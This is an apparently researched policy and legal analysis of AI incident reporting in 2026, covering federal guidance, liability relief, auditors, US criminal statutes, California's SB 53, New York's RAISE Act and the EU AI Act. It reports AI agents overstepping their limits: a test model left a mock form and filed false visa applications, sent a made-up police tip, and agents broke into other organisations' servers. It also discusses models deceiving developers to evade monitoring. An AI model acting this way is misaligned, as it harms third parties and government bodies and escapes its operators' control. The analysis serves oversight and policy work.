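Judging by their dealings with the administration, other developers seem to prefer negotiating with the Force to testing its authority in court. In May, sources at top AI companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating with the White House's plans for AI security, which Axios attributed partly to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps". On December 3, company leaders agreed with the Force's chairs on deadlines for the accord.

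Members of Congress had been pressing Anthropic for answers before the directive. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. They had asked this on August 10, but the company's first reply had not addressed it. They also asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs. Members who write a letter can only repeat a question that the company leaves unanswered, whereas a committee can use a subpoena to compel an answer. The Force's leaders were in much the same position as the letter writers when they demanded "full transparency" from Anthropic.

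Before October 9, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. The directive partly meets the first demand, at least in its wording, but does nothing about the second. In June, Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, had suggested that the "chaotic" restrictions on Fable 5 might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The directive resembles those restrictions in one respect, since officials again made a demand first and left the procedure for later.

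The directive did not provide for an investigator, which may matter more than its lack of a penalty. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams after the Hugging Face intrusion, compared AI incidents with plane crashes, which government experts investigate with the power to compel evidence and preserve records. They said no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do this for AI, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the intrusion had needed OpenAI's consent.

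## The reporting system, liability relief and outside auditors that followed

On October 9 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports without saying where companies should send them or who would check them. Over the next eight weeks the administration began to address these omissions, though none of its steps legally obliges companies to do anything. It assigned an official to build a reporting channel, published guidance, recommended that regulators treat AI companies more leniently, and agreed on dates for hiring auditors.

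### The channel Emil Michael is to build

On October 15 the Force put Michael in charge of building an early-warning channel for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. By early December the Force had not published a reporting form, a definition of an incident or a deadline for reports, and there was no sign that the channel was running.

The last news of the reporting system dates from mid-November, when Michael told a White House meeting that he was still working with AI companies on standard reporting protocols, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is weak evidence, because Emergent is a software vendor and its article gets the date of the meeting wrong, but it fits the lack of any announcement since.

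Incident reports may pass through an industry body. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) says that contact between the Force and the companies will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The article does not mention incident reports specifically. If they took the same route, developers could learn from each other's mistakes more easily, but the government's early warning would first pass through a group that the companies run.

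Eight weeks without a form is not slow by federal standards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule that would make reports mandatory under the 2022 cyber incident law was still awaiting White House review on November 10.

### The guidance of October 16

Companies can already report incidents voluntarily. The day after Michael got his assignment, three federal bodies published joint guidance on incidents during AI training and testing: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. The guidance includes channels for sharing information with all three, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a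 Building Block of AI Governance*.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, from preparation to reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The October 9 directive had not distinguished between these three audiences.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments. In a press release on October 20, NSA (2026) said that the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices. The guidance is voluntary, so a company breaks no rule if it reports late or not at all.

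Several of the practices would have helped in the visa case. The agencies recommend that developers limit an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses where possible. With such a list, a model whose practice form failed to load could not have reached the State Department's site. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's set-up, and to check and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work after an incident. Anthropic could have taken that last step after the single application in May, but only if it had noticed the application.

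The document also gives the first federal definition of what companies might report. In a "control incident", an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, which excludes jailbreaks. Michael's channel is supposed to cover jailbreaks, so a company may have to work with two lists of reportable incidents.

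Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, and he is probably right. The model broke at least an implicit limit by leaving the practice form for the live site, and an explicit one if Anthropic had told it not to submit the form. The agencies also list unauthorised interactions with external parties as an example of a control incident. The incident may not count as "significant", though, because nobody processed the forms. The agencies left a common severity score for future work and asked organisations to set their own criteria in the meantime, which gives a company some room to rate its own incident as too small to report.

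The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a harder case. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks on web pages and carry them out, so a company in its position that preferred not to report the tip could argue that it had instructed the model to do something of this kind. The agencies' mention of implicit policies might still cover the tip, since no operator wants a model to send the police a made-up witness statement.

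The NSA's press release adds to the confusion by defining an incident more loosely, as a significant action with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. That definition would cover the tip more clearly, if an unread message counts as an impact, but it would leave out failures that never reach anyone outside the company. The joint document is more carefully worded and is the better guide.

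The definition is also easier for a company to apply than the word "fraudulent" in the October 9 statement, because the company can compare what the agent did with what the operator had allowed.

The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. If Anthropic's staff had stopped the model when it started looking for the real form after the practice one failed, that would have been a near-miss worth reporting. Hoefer argues that such reports can reveal failures that repeatedly come close to happening, which a single accident cannot.

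### The November recommendation on liability

Hoefer also writes that a candid incident report can be used against the company that files it. Such a report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects to be punished based on its own report will tend to write a vague one or find reasons not to send it.

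The Force discussed this problem at a closed White House meeting on November 12. Eastland (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that the Force's officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The officials argued that older standards for acting against companies over cyber incidents may be outdated and may discourage them from sharing information.

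This account comes from one administration official who asked not to be named. The Force has not published the recommendation. Emergent's article describes it as "officially announced", but Eastland's source wanted anonymity because the meeting was not public.

The recommendation does not bind the agencies, but they could follow it without waiting for Congress because an agency usually has wide discretion over which cases to pursue. In that respect, the recommendation has a stronger legal basis than the October directive.

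The relief would protect companies from only one of the three readers Hoefer worries about. Federal regulators might hold back, but private plaintiffs, states and cities could still sue. "Regulatory liability" would not normally include criminal prosecution. The Philadelphia police are a city department, and the State Department does not regulate Anthropic, so the relief might have made little difference to either case.

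Nobody has made public whether a company must report an incident to receive the liability relief, or what happens when the year of relief ends. If agencies are more lenient with every AI company for a year, a firm that hides an incident gains as much as one that discloses it. The general time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so an agency could wait out the year and still act on a report in 2028. A company's lawyers would want written answers to both questions before advising it to report.

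Aviation offers some support for the Force's reasoning. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others for the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots know these terms before they file.

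Those exclusions exist because relief can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. A developer that expects to pay for its models' mistakes has a reason to build better test environments and read more transcripts. If a report cancels the penalty, the developer can save money on precautions and send reports instead. This danger is small when relief covers only honest mistakes, but larger when a company had reason to know of a risk and carried on. The 19 visa applications in August would be a borderline case, since the same kind of test had probably gone wrong in May, although there is no evidence that Anthropic knew this at the time.

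Relief of this kind was a sharp change of tone from October 9, when the Force's leaders wrote that late notice would "not be tolerated". Days after the accord was signed, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also raised the threat of legal action over the safety of AI products. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) described the administration in mid-October as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. In her November article, she called the new approach a "turnaround".

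The two positions could work together. Leniency for those who come forward is most attractive when staying silent is risky, which is how competition authorities persuade cartel members to confess. But the Force has never specified a penalty for staying silent. Without one, a company that doubts anyone will discover an incident has little to gain by reporting it.

### Auditors and internal controls

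The September 29 accord set no dates for its promises. On December 3 the Force's leaders met the six companies that had signed it and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening on one of its X accounts, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
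| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor has to finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | When the controls themselves must be working |
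| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the meeting has to take place by then |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement saying the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access is a fair description of what happened on the State Department's website. The directive had asked for safeguards in general terms, and now the companies have to say what theirs will be.

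Stan reports that the pledges are still voluntary, and Faisal reports that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date. But the dates make the promises easier to check. On January 1, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will be in an awkward position.

What the auditors can find out will depend on what the companies let them see, and the December commitments, as reported, do not set a minimum level of access. An auditor who reads a company's policies can confirm that they exist, but one who can search its transcripts could check the company's account of its incidents. Anthropic has agreed to give METR something close to that access for the four cybersecurity incidents.

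Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Listed companies do the same with their financial auditors, but in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline those auditors. AI auditors have no such overseer and no agreed standards to audit against. Under the December timetable, the auditor may start work a month before the company finishes writing its own minimum standards, and a company that wanted an easy audit could keep those standards low.

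A board committee that met by January 31 would be reviewing compliance with standards that might be only days old, at a time when the audit had barely begun. The date may have more to do with the Force's own deadline, since its 120 days run out less than two weeks later and it will want to show some progress.

The reported commitments also do not require an auditor to tell the government about an incident, so an affected agency would still depend on the company to report it. The timetable covers only the six signatories, although Jay Clayton, the Force's chairman, said at the November meeting that more companies could join the accord.

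### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, which appears to be the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the most obvious federal body to check what companies report. It helped write the definition of a control incident and is one of the three recipients of reports under the October guidance. Emergent also lists it, with the NSA, as a tester of new models before release. Its staff are therefore likely to know what a model can do and whether a developer's explanation is plausible.

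On November 8 the Associated Press, relying on unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The arrangement has a reasonable defence. CAISSI never had the independence of a court or an inspector general, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. The White House also needs to know quickly about a serious incident, and an informal call is faster than a memo that passes through several offices at Commerce.

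Checking an incident report requires a willingness to contradict someone, and the White House has an interest in the result. It signed the accord with the companies and presents their cooperation as a success, so it might prefer a mild finding about a company it is on good terms with. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for part of 2026 and might welcome a harsh finding about that company. The AP's story is not evidence that anyone has changed a technical finding, but an informal reporting line leaves few records, so outsiders could not easily tell if someone did.

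After the June shutdown of two Anthropic models, developers could also be more cautious about what they put in a report to CAISSI if they expect it to reach the White House. A year of relief from regulators would not reassure them much. In the aviation system, pilots send their reports to NASA because NASA cannot fine them or take away their licences.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that existing arrangements do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported or independently investigated. The new arrangements leave this problem largely unsolved, because the companies will pay their own auditors and CAISSI may take instructions from the White House.

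Congress dealt with a similar conflict in the 1970s, when it took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department so that crash investigators could criticise the department freely. Investigators might need the same freedom for a full investigation of the visa case, since they would have to ask why the State Department apparently noticed none of the 20 applications it received from an AI model.

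## What existing law says about false filings and incident reports

By early December no prosecutor had announced an investigation or a charge over the visa applications, and most of the published legal commentary dealt with the summer's hacks. Based on what is known, the filings probably broke no federal criminal law, because no person seems to have been aware of them. They also probably fell below the threshold of every AI reporting law.

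### False statements and visa fraud

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A visa application falls within that jurisdiction, so the open questions are whether the forms contained false statements, whether those statements were material, and who knew they were false.

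The forms were almost certainly false in some respects, although nobody has published the answers. No report suggests that a real traveller signed any of them. If the forms were "incomplete", as Cross says, they contained fewer false answers, but any signature was still false.

A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, whether or not it did. The State Department processed none of the applications, but that alone is not a defence. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that a form with no accompanying fee, passport or interview could never have influenced anyone. A court would probably disagree, because consular officers rely on answers about identity and travel to make their decisions.

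The charge would fail for lack of knowledge. The speaker has to know that the statement is false, and since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" also means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. If Anthropic's staff thought the model was filling in a mock form, none of them knew that any statement was going to the government.

The visa fraud statute, section 1546, fits the forms more closely. It covers anyone who knowingly signs a false statement of material fact in an immigration application under penalty of perjury, and the DS-160 tells applicants that they are signing under that penalty. It also covers knowingly presenting an application that has no reasonable basis in law or fact, which fairly describes a visa request for a traveller who does not exist. An ordinary first offence carries up to ten years in prison. But this statute, too, requires that the person acted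 knowingly.

Immigration law also has a civil penalty for false filings. Under section 1324c of Title 8, the government can fine a company that files an immigration application in "reckless disregard" of the fact that it is false. The fines run from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per document, so the fines for 20 forms would probably total less than $100,000. Recklessness is much easier to prove than knowledge that the application was false, and a test that let an agent reach a real government form might count as reckless. However, the company must still have known it was filing the document, and Anthropic's staff apparently did not know that anything was being filed.

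### Unauthorised computer access

The third federal offence comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or section 1030. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists five things a company must prove when it sues under the Act's main provision: the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, took it from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A prosecutor does not have to prove the $5,000 loss for the basic offence, but must prove that the access was intentional and unauthorised.

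The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit for the visa applications because anyone may open the form. The Supreme Court treats authorisation as a question of whether a gate is "up or down", and the department leaves the form open to the public. A false answer on it does not make the access unauthorised. The Act's separate offence for government computers covers only nonpublic ones. The October cases in which Claude models ran commands on other organisations' servers are a closer fit.

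A recent ruling shows how courts may treat AI agents under the Act. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that shops on a user's behalf. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

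The outcome depended on how the assistant worked. It took screenshots on the user's own machine and sent them to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Cooley notes that the result might differ if a company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly.

Anthropic would get little help from this ruling, because in an internal test the company is both the developer and the user. Its staff set the task, and the agent probably ran on machines that Anthropic owned or rented. If anyone accessed the State Department's site in the legal sense, Anthropic did. Its better defences are that the site was open to the public and that nobody intended the visit.

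Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that even the summer's hacks probably did not violate the Act, partly because no human decided to break in. The hacks differ in this way from the Morris worm of 1988, to which some people had compared them. Robert Morris, who was convicted under the same law after his program spread out of control across the early internet, meant it to enter other people's computers and only misjudged how fast it would copy itself. The appeals court held that the prosecution had to prove he intended the access, but not the damage. In the visa test, even the visit to the real site was apparently a mistake.

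A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic deliberately gave its agents live web access and so intended them to visit websites. That might establish intentional access, but it would not show that visiting a public website was unauthorised.

### Whose knowledge counts

At the hearing in the Amazon case, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The court gave a narrower answer in writing, calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

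The same reasoning would probably apply to false statements. Suppose the visa transcripts showed the model writing that the site was real, that its answers were invented and that it would submit them anyway. This would be strong evidence of a fault in the model, but it would not give Anthropic the knowledge that the statutes require. The law treats a company as knowing what its employees and other human agents know. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the law does not attribute knowledge from the program to its owner.

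A prosecutor would therefore have to find a person to charge. Someone who tells a model to file false applications is as guilty as someone who types them in, because federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes another to commit the forbidden act. An employee who found the May application and then restarted the same test unchanged would be in a weaker legal position than one who never saw it. A court can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if someone believed it was highly probable that false forms were reaching the government and took active steps to avoid finding out, but leaving transcripts unread is not enough. No public evidence points to any of these situations.

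This gives companies an awkward incentive not to watch their agents closely, since a company is safer from prosecution when its staff know little about what its agents do. Criminal law allows this because it reserves punishment for people who chose to do wrong.

Federal officials have shown little interest in extending the reach of existing law. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story from two weeks before the visa disclosure, reports that some legal experts expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, but that does not commit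 it to act when it is unclear whether the law was violated. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders wrote of "fraudulent" use but did not identify an offence.

### Negligence

The company could be found negligent even if no one knew about the filings, provided it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told the AP that an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it. His analogy may imply a stricter rule than he meant, because American courts generally hold a tiger's keeper liable even if the cage was locked. Nobody yet knows whether they will treat AI agents as strictly.

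Anthropic would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care in the visa case. The test involved a government form, and the agent could reach the real one. Nineteen of the applications came in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models under test had reached real systems. Limiting the agent to a list of approved addresses would have been an easy precaution.

But a negligence claim also requires harm, and there is hardly any here. The department would have to base its claim on the time its staff spent finding and deleting 20 records, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A person whose real name and passport number appeared on one of the forms might have a better claim if the form caused problems with a later application.

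The criminal statutes require a guilty mind, whether or not the filing caused damage. Negligence requires damage, so neither covers a false filing that no person intended and that hurt nobody.

The summer's hacks did more harm, and one has led to a lawsuit. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. The Ninth Circuit did not settle that question, because its ruling did not cover claims based on negligence or contract.

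Section 1001 also punishes concealing a material fact from the government, but courts generally apply this only when another law required the person to disclose that fact. Whether Anthropic's delay in telling the State Department could matter legally therefore depends on whether any law required it to report the incident.

### California's definition of an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Developers of frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

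- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

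A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The visa applications injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident, and they came nowhere near a catastrophe, which rules out the second. The fourth kind covers a model deceiving its developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception. The form-filling exercise was presumably not such a test, but there is no account of the model deceiving Anthropic, and anyone who read the transcript could apparently see the practice form. The fourth kind also requires an increased risk of mass harm, which is hard to see in a tourist visa form.

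The state has already applied this threshold to a far worse case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI was slightly less certain, finding that three of the four categories did not apply but that the breach might meet parts of the fourth. The 20 unprocessed forms do not meet the threshold, since even a break-in to a company's servers by 700 agents did not clearly qualify.

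The law may not have required a report about the visa model. It only encourages reports for models below the computing threshold, and Anthropic reportedly called this one a research model and not one of its frontier models. The company may not have been using "frontier" in the law's sense.

Under the text that CounselStack publishes, a developer that must report an incident has 15 days from discovering it to send the report to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill instead counted the 15 days from the incident itself. That would have put the deadline for the May application in mid-June at the latest, months before Anthropic seems to have known about the application.

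Even a timely report to California might not have reached the State Department, because Cal OES is allowed but not required to pass reports to the federal government. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 Cal OES will publish only anonymised totals. Members of the public can also report incidents through the office's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, the recipient of a false form first has to realise that a model sent it.

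### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally had its own definition of a safety incident. Amendments in 2026 brought that definition close to California's, so the visa applications would fall outside it for the same reasons. Reports are due within 72 hours, sooner than in California, and go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to apply to the visa case. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

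The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

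A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, defines "undue delay" in days. The first report is due within two days for harm to infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. Separate reporting rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help officials examine visa applications but not tools that fill them in.

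Only the clause on fundamental rights could cover the 20 forms. US visa applicants are foreigners, and if the model used the details of a real person in the EU, it might have breached European data protection law. If the applicants were invented, there would be nothing to report. The Act also may not apply to an unreleased model, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but the Act uses that phrase to mean planned trials of a product, which does not fit well with an agent that went beyond a mock form.

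| Law | Who must be told, and when | Did the 20 applications require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | No: no injury, no catastrophic risk and no known deception of the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No: similar definition, and not in force until January 2027 |
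| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Probably not, unless the model used a real person's data in breach of EU law |

### Federal pre-emption and a possible route through California

Congress can override state AI laws, but it does not appear to have done so. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. California was still planning to extend its law in November 2026.

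Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but failing to meet them violates California law.

This could give legal force to the voluntary guidance on "control incidents" that three federal bodies published in October. The guidance's definition of such incidents probably covers the visa applications. If California designated the guidance and Anthropic opted in, the company could face a state penalty for ignoring it. The state would first have to decide that the guidance was strict enough, which is doubtful because it sets no fixed deadlines. The Force's statement of October 9 is even vaguer and much less likely to qualify.

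### Why the thresholds are so high

The California law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), present incident reports as a way for the government to respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A report about a misdirected form would be of little use to an official worried about a model that helps to make a biological weapon.

SB 53 is narrow partly for political reasons. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 as its replacement. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, now says that choosing the narrower version was a mistake, according to Pho. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own initiative as an incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It probably would not have covered the visa applications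 either.

LawAI objects that the bar is "exceptionally high" for a reporting requirement that takes little effort to meet, and that governments would want such information before a disaster. The visa case supports the objection. A model that leaves a practice page for a live one makes the same error whether the form is for a tourist visa or a bank transfer, and which form it reaches is mostly luck. A law that requires reports only after serious harm will miss the early cases, when the fault is still easy to fix.

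None of the summer's breakouts triggered SB 53, and OpenAI, which once fought the law, has asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On November 18 the state published recommendations to widen incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

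### What a lower threshold would cost

The rate of minor unintended actions is not public. If one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic reviewed contained one, and the law required a report for each, Anthropic alone would have had to file about 920 reports. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would have had to file about 9,200.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report that a developer submits, so a large number of trivial reports would take staff away from the serious ones. Companies that feared a penalty would make this worse by reporting anything doubtful. For comparison, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule on cyber incidents would bring in about 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost industry and government around $2.6 billion.

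The number of reports depends heavily on how the law counts incidents. The 20 visa applications probably came from one faulty test and would need only one report. A developer could also report minor cases as totals in a regular table. California could adapt the channel it already uses to collect periodic summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

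A lower threshold could be limited to false information sent to a real public body. It would then cover the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip but not the link shorteners, and would probably produce few reports. It would do the most good if the developer also had to tell the body that received the information, which none of the three laws requires.
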